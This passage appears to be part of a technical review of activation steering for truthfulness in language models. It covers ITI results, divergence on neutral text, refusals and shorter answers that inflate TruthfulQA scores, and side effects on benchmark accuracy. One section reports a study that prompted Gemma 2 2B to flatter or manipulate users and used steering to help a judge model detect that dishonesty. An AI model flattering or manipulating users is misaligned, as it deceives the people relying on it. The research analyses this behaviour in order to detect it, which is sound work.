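Judges also make mistakes, and their scales can be too coarse. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts on the judge's fluency scale of 0, 1 or 2 and gave the same score as the judge on 1,004 of them. Linear kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good enough to detect incoherent text. But instruction-tuned models scored close to the maximum of 2 even under steering, which leaves little room to detect a slight decline.

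### ITI's results from 2023

Li and colleagues reported results under more than one protocol. In the LLaMA-7B comparison below, they fitted each method on 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, because that was the most that would fit as worked examples in a few-shot prompt. The scores are averages over three runs.

| LLaMA-7B | Truthfulness rate | True\*informative score | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | KL |
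|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 2.10 | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 2.48 | 11.9 | 0.40 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

ITI raised the truthfulness rate by 17.5 points and increased perplexity on web text by about 38%. If the KL divergence is measured from the unsteered model to the steered one, a value of 0.40 means that a typical token from the unsteered model is about two-thirds as likely under steering.

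Fine-tuning appears to give a similar truthfulness rate with almost no increase in cross-entropy or KL on web text. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on true and false answers, both measures rose drastically, so they alternated this training with more training on Open Web Text. They measured cross-entropy and KL on the same collection, which favors fine-tuning in the comparison and would explain why the fine-tuned model predicted web text slightly better than the original. The result shows that a model can become more truthful on TruthfulQA without drifting far on web text, but not that fine-tuning would cause so little drift on other text.

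Few-shot prompting matched ITI's truthfulness rate and had a higher true\*informative score. It doesn't directly change the weights or activations, so the model behaves as before once the user removes the examples. Its side effects while the examples are in the prompt are unknown. Combining ITI with few-shot prompting raised the truthfulness rate by another 4 points, but the added divergence from the unsteered model was not measured.

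For Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation instead. They derived the directions from half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

| | Truthfulness rate | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 2.56 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 2.92 | 18.5 | 0.61 |
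| Vicuna | 55.6% | 2.63 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 3.36 | 28.8 | 1.41 |

Both models gained about 33 points, but Vicuna diverged more than twice as far, and its perplexity on web text doubled. Li and colleagues describe the increases in loss and divergence as relatively low. That is fair for LLaMA-7B and perhaps Alpaca, but hard to defend for Vicuna.

The rise in cross-entropy was not far below the KL in LLaMA-7B (0.32 against 0.40), but only about half of it in Vicuna (0.73 against 1.41). The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues may explain the difference. The two quantities are equal for a model that already predicts the test text perfectly, and Vicuna's later training on conversations had taken it further from web text than LLaMA-7B was. Some of the changes in Vicuna's predictions may therefore have raised cross-entropy on web text only a little. This explanation is tentative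 because Li and colleagues do not make clear which model's predictions come first in their KL.

### The same strength can disturb a model more or less

In other tests on LLaMA-7B, also with two-fold cross-validation, Li and colleagues compared directions and places to steer, searching for the best strength separately for each option. One direction came from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction using unlabeled pairs of opposite answers.

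| Direction | Where it enters | α | Truthfulness rate | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | Selected heads | 20 | 32.3% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Selected heads | 5 | 34.7% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | Selected heads | 15 | 36.3% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | Selected heads | 20 | 45.1% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Mean difference | All heads | 5 | 37.1% | 2.19 | 0.08 |
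| Mean difference | Selected coordinates | 15 | 55.3% | 4.01 | 1.95 |

At α = 20, the mean difference caused more than 13 times as much divergence as a random direction did. The direction from contrast-consistent search caused as much divergence at α = 5 as the probe weights did at α = 15. So α alone is a poor measure of how much steering disturbs the model.

Some of the gap between the random direction and the mean difference may arise because ITI scales α by the standard deviation of activations along the steering direction. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the same α can shift them by different distances.

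Pushes of equal size can still have very different effects, depending on their direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards different directions by the same angle while keeping their length fixed. Small rotations had little effect on later layers, which suggests that the model can absorb them. Larger rotations towards meaningful directions, such as a contrast between male and female subjects, generally changed the later layers more than rotations towards random directions did. Measured by KL, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. These tests did not include truthfulness, and they rotated activations at an early layer.

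The last row of the ITI table shows how much it matters where the model is steered. For this row, Li and colleagues trained one probe on the outputs of all heads together. They then steered the activation coordinates with the largest probe weights, using as many coordinates as the selected heads contain. Perplexity on web text rose from 8.7 to about 55, even though α was lower than for whole heads. TruthfulQA alone would show a clear improvement, because this version had the highest truthfulness rate in the table and a true\*informative score of 39.2%, well above the unsteered model's 30.5%.

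Steering all heads at α = 5 changed the model far less, but it also improved truthfulness less. Li and colleagues take the results as support for choosing a few whole heads. That seems reasonable for LLaMA-7B, but the table includes only one strength for each option, so it doesn't show which has the best trade-off curve.

The same weakness affects the comparison of directions. The mean difference gained 13.5 points of truthfulness against 4.7 for the probe weights, but with more than four times the KL. Under the quadratic law, reducing its KL from 0.27 to 0.06 would mean lowering the strength to about 9.4. If the gain fell in proportion to strength, it would be about 6.4 points. The mean difference would still be ahead, but by much less than in the table.

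These results are also not directly comparable with the first comparison. With α = 20 and half the questions used for fitting, cross-entropy was 2.41, lower than the 2.48 in the test with 5% of the questions. The amount of data differed, and cross-entropy had a standard deviation of about 0.08 across repeated runs, so the lower value doesn't show that ITI becomes less harmful in some range of strengths.

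### Comparing directions at equal KL

A fairer comparison sets the strength of each direction so that all of them cause the same KL divergence on neutral text. *SteerCheck* (2026), a procedure for auditing steering vectors, explains why this is better than giving the vectors equal length. For a weak push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, the divergence is approximately:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top} F\, v$$

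The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each direction. Two vectors can have the same length but very different values of $v^{\top}Fv$. If one value is four times the other, the vector with the larger value causes the same divergence at half the strength.

*SteerCheck* searches for the strength at which each direction reaches a KL of 0.09 to 0.11 over 16 tokens of neutral text. The search doesn't use the behaviour under test, so it can't be biased towards the strength that gives the best result. Off-target KL can also be used to compare two ways of applying steering. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), dual steering, which accounts for how activations turn into probabilities, changed unrelated predictions less than plain addition did.

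Sadeghi and Becker applied the equal-KL approach to truthfulness in three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They did not compare only a probe and a mean difference, but a whole family of directions between them:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among true answers and among false answers. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which answers of the same kind already vary a lot, which helps a probe distinguish true answers from false ones. This correction disappears when λ is very large, leaving only the mean difference.

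For each direction, Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths and measured the KL divergence of the next-token predictions after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then interpolated between these strengths to estimate the effect on truthfulness at a fixed KL divergence. They measured this effect as the change in the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one.

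| Model | KL budget (nats) | Change in margin with the mean difference (nats) | Effect of the probe, relative to the mean difference | Same comparison with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen | 0.0020 | 0.60 | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma | 0.0020 | 0.56 | 64% | 130% |

In the main tests, which produced the 21–64% range given earlier, no direction in the family was clearly better for steering than the mean difference. This supports the ordering in Li and colleagues' table and rules out the explanation that the mean difference steers better only because it disturbs neutral text more.

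The probe and the mean difference point in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46, which explains much of the gap. The probe disturbs neutral text less per unit of strength, so the budget allows steering 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. But if only the component along the mean difference affects the answers, the probe should still have only about a third of the mean difference's effect. This prediction is close for Qwen, somewhat too high for LLaMA and much too low for Gemma.

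Gemma is also the exception in the last column. In the main tests, the steering prompt contained an instruction missing from the text used to find the directions. When Sadeghi and Becker removed it, the mean difference's effect in Gemma fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and the probe steered better than the mean difference. The best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did. That pattern is more reliable than the 21–64% figure, which depends on the prompts.

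The budgets were also very small. ITI's KL of 0.40 on LLaMA-7B was 200 to 300 times as large, although the models, texts and token positions differ. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the probe remained weaker in all three models. Even the largest of these budgets was far below the divergence in the ITI experiments, so the results may not hold for steering strong enough to harm fluency.

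Sadeghi and Becker also caution that equal KL on neutral text may not mean equal disruption of a task. Their KL budget covers only the next token after a neutral sentence, not the TruthfulQA questions or a full answer.

One of their additional tests shows how the two can differ. It used a method that rotates each activation by an amount set by a gate, which depends on the activation's direction. In Qwen, near the best probe direction, the gate's average value was 0.07 on neutral sentences but 0.19 on truthfulness questions. For the mean difference, it was 0.89 and 0.67. With KL matched on neutral text, the probe therefore intervened more strongly on the questions than the budget suggested. Plain addition has no gate, but a model can still be more sensitive to the same added vector on one kind of text than another, such as a Wikipedia sentence and a question about a common misconception.

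## Informativeness, non-answers and answer length

A steered model can stay fluent, and close to its original predictions on ordinary text, while giving less informative answers. TruthfulQA's informativeness rate falls when the model declines to answer, but the benchmark is much less sensitive to answers becoming shorter or vaguer without turning into refusals.

### Why ITI's score peaks and then falls

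Li and colleagues varied the steering strength α and the number of steered heads on LLaMA-7B. As the strength increased, the true\*informative score rose and then fell. They also counted the model's "I have no comment" replies at different values of α and found that these became more common as truthfulness rose.

The standard prompt already encourages this reply, so steering only has to make it more likely. The number of non-answers therefore depends on the prompt as well as on α, and the score might peak at a different α if the prompt didn't encourage this reply.

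The product of truthfulness $T$ and informativeness $I$ peaks where the relative gain in one equals the relative loss in the other:

$$\frac{T'(\alpha)}{T(\alpha)} = -\frac{I'(\alpha)}{I(\alpha)}$$

Four more points of truthfulness raise the product of truthfulness and informativeness by 10% when truthfulness is 40%, but by only 4.4% when it is 90%. At 90%, truthfulness also has little room left to rise, while non-answers can still become much more common. If they do, the product eventually falls.

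A rising product does not require the model to state any additional truths. Suppose a model answers every question informatively and gets 30% right. Steering then replaces some of the false answers with "I have no comment" and changes nothing else:

| Share of non-answers | Truthfulness rate | Informativeness rate | True\*informative score | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
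| 20% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 35% | 65% | 65% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The score follows a full inverted U even though the model never gives a new correct answer. Replacing a false answer with a refusal can be an improvement, but not the same improvement as replacing it with a correct answer.

### Recovering informativeness from the published scores

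The main results for ITI include truthfulness and the product of truthfulness and informativeness, but not informativeness alone. Dividing the product by truthfulness gives an estimate of informativeness, which for Vicuna with ITI is 83.5% (74.0 / 88.6).

The two rates also set a minimum for the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If 88.6% of answers are truthful and 16.5% are uninformative, at least 72.1% must be truthful and informative. The actual share is probably close to this minimum, because non-answers count as truthful. In the GPT-3 results described earlier, the minimum for the "no comment" prompt is 58.1 + 63.3 − 100 = 21.4%, which equals the share Lin and colleagues measured.

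| Model | Truthfulness rate | Informativeness rate (by division) | True\*informative score | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 96.5% | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1% | 88.6% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99.4% | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 97.7% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 92.6% | 51.5% | 48.2% |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 83.5% | 74.0% | 72.1% |

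ITI did more than produce refusals in all three models. Even in LLaMA-7B, at least 37.7% of answers with steering were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 31.6% (the truthfulness rate) without it. But non-answers may account for much of LLaMA-7B's gain in truthfulness, since its share of uninformative answers rose by about 8 percentage points while truthfulness rose by 17.5.

Alpaca and Vicuna gained about the same in truthfulness, but the share of uninformative answers rose by less than 2 points for Alpaca and about 9 for Vicuna. Vicuna started out more truthful, so it had fewer false answers to correct, and those may have been to questions it could not answer. Alpaca never reached Vicuna's level of truthfulness, so these results don't show whether it would have stayed informative at that level.

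The supervised fine-tuned model hardly diverged from LLaMA-7B on web text, but the same division gives it an informativeness of only 76.6%, well below ITI's 88.6% at a similar truthfulness rate. A model can therefore have a small KL divergence on web pages and still give many more uninformative answers to questions.

All these rates come from automatic judges. In a blind test, Li and colleagues had people rate answers from LLaMA-7B with and without ITI. Compared with these ratings, the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but there was no sign of bias towards either version. The comparison between steered and unsteered answers is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

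### Multiple-choice scores can keep rising past the peak

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, swept the strength of a method that steers only when the model's activations look untruthful. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and varied both the strength and the number of steered heads. The truthfulness rate and both multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, kept improving as the two settings increased, while informativeness fell. The true\*informative score peaked at 18 heads and a strength of 60, a different setting from the one that was best for MC2. (This strength is not in ITI's units.)

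Multiple-choice and free-generation scores diverge because the model writes no text in the multiple-choice track. Steering that makes true options more likely therefore improves multiple-choice scores even if the model would refuse to answer when writing freely. When the reference answer is "I have no comment", steering towards refusal directly improves the multiple-choice score.

The comparison between methods shows the same problem:

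| Llama 2 7B chat | Truthfulness rate | Informativeness rate | True\*informative score | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 71.6% | 83.8% | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues, probe weights | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 48.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues, mean difference | 88.4% | 95.0% | 83.9% | 46.1% |

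Contrastive activation addition slightly improved both truthfulness and MC1, but one answer in six became uninformative, and the product of truthfulness and informativeness fell below that of the unsteered model. Of the two versions of the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, the one using probe weights scores higher on multiple choice and truthfulness, while the one using the mean difference scores higher on informativeness and the product.

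ITI left almost a fifth of this model's answers uninformative, a larger loss than in any of the three models above. Such a loss is avoidable at some levels of truthfulness, since some methods that adapt the steering to the model's activations kept far more answers informative. One of them, SADI, reached 77.7% truthfulness while keeping 98.5% of answers informative.

Cheng and colleagues say informativeness falls because the model encodes more truthfulness and so is more likely to give answers that are true but uninformative. This mostly restates the result. A more specific explanation starts from the examples used to find the direction.

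### Non-answers and other surface cues in the steering direction

TruthfulQA labels some non-answers as true. Li and colleagues show a question whose gold-standard answer is "I have no comment", and they built ITI's directions from the benchmark's reference answers. Suppose that a share $s$ of the true examples are non-answers. The mean difference then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta\mu = (\mu_{\text{substantive}} - \mu_{\text{false}}) + s\,(\mu_{\text{non-answer}} - \mu_{\text{substantive}})$$

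The first part points from false answers to true answers with content. The second points from true answers with content to non-answers. Raising α scales up both, so pushing harder towards truth also pushes the model harder towards refusing. How much this matters depends on $s$ and on how much the activations for non-answers differ from those for true answers with content. Researchers could test this explanation by removing non-answers from the examples and repeating the sweep.

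The same argument applies to any surface cue that differs on average between the true and false examples, such as length, negation or cautious wording. A mean difference includes all of these cues, whether or not they are related to truth. Sadeghi and Becker used different questions to find and test their truthfulness directions, but all the questions came from TruthfulQA. They note that this design cannot distinguish better steering towards truth from a better fit to the benchmark.

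Answer length can also affect the scoring. Sadeghi and Becker's answer margin adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer. If the true answer has 12 tokens and the false one has 8, a push that lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05 reduces the margin by 0.2 nats. If the lengths are reversed, the same push raises the margin by 0.2 nats, which looks like a gain in truthfulness. The effects they measured for the mean difference were only 0.33 to 0.60 nats, so even a small change of this kind could matter.

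### Which answers turn into "I don't know"

Steering can lower informativeness by removing wrong answers or right ones, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Sadeghi and Becker measured this directly on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as who directed a film or wrote a book. They steered towards "unknown" rather than truthfulness, using the difference between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once.

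The prompt allowed the reply "I don't know", which the three models gave to 57–78% of the questions without steering. The "unknown" direction therefore mostly separates questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly.

The six attempts were five random samples and one answer generated by always choosing the most likely token. Sadeghi and Becker sorted the wrong answers for which no attempt was correct. They called an error *uncertain* if at most two of the five samples repeated the wrong answer, and *confident* if at least four did. They then steered the model with a direction computed from other questions, at a strength that gave a KL divergence of 0.0012 to 0.0018 nats on neutral text.

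| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became abstentions (percentage points) | +44 of 180 questions | +30 of 123 | +18 of 328 |
| Same, with a random direction at equal KL | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors that became abstentions | +5 of 259 questions | +4 of 83 | +2 of 576 |
| Correct answers that became abstentions | 63 of 845 (7.5%) | 14 of 472 (3.0%) | 5 of 644 (0.8%) |

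Most of the wrong answers that became abstentions were ones the model was already unsure of. Confident errors hardly changed, and these are more likely to mislead a user who judges the model by its consistency.

The random direction also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, especially at higher strengths. Steering in almost any direction therefore moves uncertain answers, and the "unknown" direction mainly produces more abstentions for the same side effect. In Qwen, the random direction achieved nearly a third of the effect, which would have been attributed to steering towards "unknown" without this control.

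The percentages make the loss of correct answers look smaller than it is, because LLaMA had far more correct answers than uncertain errors. Steering removed about 80 uncertain and 13 confident errors from LLaMA's answers, but it also removed 63 correct answers. Ignoring other kinds of error, this is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth at least two-thirds as much as giving a correct answer. The threshold is about a third for Qwen and well under a tenth for Gemma.

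TruthfulQA's truthfulness rate would rise with this steering because of the 93 errors removed, and it would not fall for the 63 correct answers lost. The informativeness rate would fall for all 156 of these answers, including those where refusing was the better response.

Stronger steering loses more correct answers for each error it removes. When Sadeghi and Becker steered LLaMA four times as hard, abstentions rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors but also by 33 points on correct answers. This removed roughly 100 confident errors and lost roughly 280 correct answers. Even if the model had also abstained on every uncertain error, it would have lost about as many correct answers as it removed confident and uncertain errors combined.

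Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer when the right one was among the model's five samples. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% of these answers in LLaMA and 3% in each of the other two models, while steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, so the differences mean little. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that small changes were enough to switch between nearly tied answers, and that steering did not retrieve the fact.

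When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that a probe flagged as ones the model probably could not answer, LLaMA lost 21 correct answers instead of 63, but its gain on uncertain errors also fell from 44 to 29 points. They then steered every question again, but weakly enough to lose the same number of correct answers as with the probe. The probe's advantage in this comparison was small in LLaMA (29 points against 25) and Gemma (17 against 15) but large in Qwen (25 against 12).

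These results may not carry over to a truthfulness vector, which could change answers as well as suppress them. But they show that researchers need to count lost correct answers separately, because neither of TruthfulQA's rates counts them.

### Shorter answers

An answer can become much shorter and still count as informative. The clearest measurement of this in honesty steering comes from *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), although the study's aim was to help a judge model detect dishonesty. It used steering to generate honest alternatives to a model's responses, which the judge could compare with the originals.

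Researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to comment briefly on 300 poems. One prompt told it to answer objectively, and the other said "I really like this poem", which tends to produce flattery. They optimised a steering vector on a single example to make the model give its objective answer after the second prompt. They did the same, with a separate vector, for 520 questions in which the second prompt told the model to manipulate the user.

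| Prompt | Mean length, unsteered | Mean length, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Poem, "answer objectively" | 593 characters | 350 characters |
| Poem, "I really like this poem" | 679 characters | 385 characters |
| Question, asked directly | 947 characters | 950 characters |
| Question, with an instruction to manipulate | 915 characters | 976 characters |

Comments on poems became 41% and 43% shorter, while answers to the other questions did not. But the model could write at most 200 tokens, and averages near 950 characters suggest that many of those other answers hit the limit, which could have hidden an increase or a decrease in their length. Eshuijs and colleagues also told their human raters that responses were often cut short.

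The study used one fixed vector for each set of prompts and did not vary its strength, so it shows that honesty steering can shorten answers but not how the effect grows with strength. The vector may also have picked up the style of its single training example. The phrase "poem uses", which appeared in that example, rose from 51 to 259 uses after the flattering prompt. The shortening is also not clearly a loss, since the prompt asked for only a few sentences.

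Shortening can also distort other measures of quality. On the poem prompts, entropy, which measures the variety of word sequences, fell from 6.67 to 5.85 and from 6.82 to 5.98. Shorter length explains nearly all of this drop, although Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that steering reduced lexical variety. A text with little repetition has an entropy close to the base-2 logarithm of its length in words, so shortening alone should lower the two values by about 0.76 and 0.82, compared with the measured falls of 0.82 and 0.84.

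### How a shorter answer can look more truthful

Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie, and it gives a long answer that makes eight claims. Six are true: she was born in Warsaw, co-discovered polonium, co-discovered radium, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and had a daughter who also won a Nobel Prize. Two are false: she discovered X-rays and taught at Oxford. After steering, the model mentions only her birth in Warsaw and her two prizes.

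| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8 | 3 |
| Correct claims | 6 | 3 |
| Factual precision (share of claims that are correct) | 75% | 100% |
| Factual recall (share of the six facts included) | 100% | 50% |
| Asserts a falsehood | Yes | No |

The short answer has perfect precision but omits half of the correct facts. Under TruthfulQA's scoring, it would be a clear improvement because it is true and informative, while the long answer would be scored as false. The short answer is better unless the reader can check the claims, in which case the long one may be better.

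Truthfulness can rise even when precision stays the same. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others:

| Claims per answer | Answers with no false claim | Correct claims per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 1.8 |

Cutting answers from ten claims to five raises the truthfulness rate by 24 points, even though each claim is no more reliable. TruthfulQA answers are usually short, so this effect is limited there, but it could be large in applications where models write several paragraphs.

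None of the studies discussed here plots answer length against the strength of truthfulness steering, so it is unknown whether length falls steadily, falls only past some strength, or depends mostly on the examples used to build a particular vector. Reporting the mean length and the number of correct claims at each strength would answer this and show how much of a gain in truthfulness comes from saying less.

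### Vaguer answers and changes in style

Steering can also change how an answer presents its content. On the manipulation questions, honesty steering made Gemma 2 2B describe itself as an AI more often. "I am an AI" appeared 88 times in the steered responses to the manipulative prompts and never in the unsteered ones. This disclaimer may be appropriate in an answer about medicine or money, but it adds no information about the question. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate honesty from stylistic features such as hedging and disclaimers.

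In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined such changes in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition to steer the models towards and away from eleven behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A judge model scored each steered and unsteered answer from 0 to 2 on 15 features of the writing. They kept only the features on which the judge agreed reasonably well with a human rater about the direction of the change.

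Each test covered one model, behaviour and feature, and 424 of the 495 tests showed a significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests that measured it and contradiction in 91%, though both remained uncommon. Steered answers offered significantly less evidence for their claims in 49% of tests and significantly more in 33%. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen but shallower in Llama and Gemma.

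Changes generally grew with the steering multiplier, so they look like a side effect of stronger steering. Measuring perplexity would miss most of them, since its correlation with the individual features never exceeded 0.38. Answer length explains some of the changes but not all, as correlations between word count and the scores reached about 0.6.

None of the eleven behaviours was factual truthfulness. The significance tests pooled results from steering in both directions and compared steered answers only with unsteered ones. The PopQA experiment shows that steering in a random direction can produce part of an effect, so some of these changes may have little to do with the behaviours themselves.

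Adarsh and colleagues could often reverse a change by adding a second vector for the affected feature. Across six features, this restored the original score in 78% of the cases they tried, and in about 93% of those successes the model still preferred the same option as under the original steering. They tested only answers that had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and used the smallest correction that worked for each. A user would not know in advance which answers needed correcting or by how much. The result still suggests that some loss of evidence or depth can be separated from the intended effect, and that a better vector might avoid it at the same strength.

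## General-knowledge accuracy under steering

In the best-known test of ITI, steering raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA, unchanged, to LLaMA-7B on three other benchmarks: Natural Questions (3,610 real Google queries), TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) and MMLU. If steering disturbed a model's predictions at random, it should lower accuracy on questions that the model usually gets right.

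| LLaMA-7B | Unsteered | With ITI | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 | 14% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% | 4.5 | 7% |

For each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote a false answer that sounded as plausible as possible, and LLaMA-7B scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. LLaMA-7B did not write any answers itself in these tests.

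### Why ITI's scores might rise

With only two candidate answers, guessing scores 50%, so the unsteered model did slightly worse than guessing on Natural Questions. Random disturbance moves accuracy towards 50%, which could explain most of the gain on Natural Questions but not the gains on TriviaQA and MMLU, where accuracy was already above 50% and rose further.

Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU improved most because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's in format and distribution. MMLU did improve most relative to its starting score, but Natural Questions gained slightly more points, and TriviaQA lost the largest share of its errors. If similarity were the main cause, TruthfulQA itself should have gained at least as much. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 0.2 points when fitted on 5% of the questions, and by 3.1 points when fitted on half of them. This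 is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TruthfulQA's false answers are unusually tempting.

Another possibility is that LLaMA-7B handled multiple-choice tests poorly before steering. It had no instruction tuning and scored only 11 points above guessing on MMLU. Steering that made it treat the text as an exam, or reduced a bias toward one answer letter, would raise its score without making it more truthful.

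A real gain in truthfulness would explain why all three scores rose. The TriviaQA gain is the best evidence for this, because the unsteered model could already handle the format and chose the true answer nine times in ten. But TriviaQA's gain was also the smallest of the three in points.

These data cannot distinguish between the three explanations because they cover only one weak model at one steering strength. Steering along a random direction would show whether the truthful direction matters, and counting how often the model chooses each letter with and without steering would show whether its letter preference changes. Repeating the test on stronger models would show whether the gain depends on starting with a weak model.

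### Four methods on instruction-tuned models

Results on instruction-tuned models are less favourable. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, steered models towards eight targets, including hallucination, refusal and survival instinct. They measured the effect on MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (language understanding). Each method used one steering strength, fixed beforehand on calibration data.

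All four methods add a vector at a single layer. Contrastive activation addition uses the mean of the contrastive differences, while PCA uses their main axis of variation. TopPC is a variant of PCA that draws on deeper layers. This version of ITI does not directly retest Li and colleagues' method, because it uses a classifier's weights in the residual stream rather than mean differences in selected attention heads.

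The table shows the average change over the eight targets, in percentage points.

| Model and method | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, contrastive activation addition | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 | −11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, TopPC | −19.9 | −14.0 | −15.8 | +3.4 | −11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, ITI version | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 | −5.0 |
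| Llama 2 13B chat, contrastive activation addition | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat, PCA | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat, TopPC | −3.8 | +0.5 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 2 13B chat, ITI version | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Small differences in accuracy mean little, because even the unsteered scores, which should be identical for every target, vary by up to three points on the same benchmark.

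The higher GLUE scores probably don't mean the model got better. Most GLUE tasks have two or three options, so the unsteered 7B model's score of about 32% was no better than guessing, and random damage to the model could raise it. Without GLUE, PCA's average loss on the 7B model grows from 11.8 to 17 points.

Contrastive activation addition ran at a strength of 1, while the other three methods used 20 on both Llama models, and the units may differ, so its apparently small effect on accuracy is hard to compare with theirs. Ding and colleagues attribute part of the gap between methods to the direction of the steering vectors. For refusal on the 7B model, where the ITI version lost 11.3 points on average and contrastive activation addition gained 1.5, they note that the ITI vector overlapped more with the direction that favours correct answers. But the overlaps were 0.086 and 0.078, a difference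 too small to explain much of the gap.

### Hallucination compared with other targets

Hallucination is the target closest to truthfulness. Separating it from the other seven changes the conclusion for MMLU more than for the average of the four benchmarks.

| Model and method | MMLU, hallucination | MMLU, other targets | Four benchmarks, hallucination | Four benchmarks, other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
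| 7B, contrastive activation addition | +2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 7B, PCA | −10 | −15.0 | −12.8 | −11.7 |
| 7B, TopPC | −8 | −14.9 | −11.3 | −11.6 |
| 7B, ITI version | −3 | −5.6 | −3.3 | −5.2 |
| 13B, contrastive activation addition | +1 | +2.6 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| 13B, PCA | +4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| 13B, TopPC | +1 | +0.4 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| 13B, ITI version | +1 | +1.4 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

Testing only on MMLU can miss accuracy losses from hallucination steering. On the 13B model, MMLU rose slightly under every method, but three of the four methods lowered RACE and OpenBookQA by three to five points. On Gemma 7B, PCA and TopPC lowered the same two benchmarks by six or seven points while MMLU held steady.

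Some of the losses came without stronger control. On the 13B model, the ITI version raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.53 to 0.66, and contrastive activation addition raised it to 0.60. PCA lowered it to 0.51, so it reduced reading comprehension without improving control. The 7B model does not allow a reliable comparison, because its published control scores for hallucination are identical to those for corrigibility under every method, and one set may be a copy of the other.

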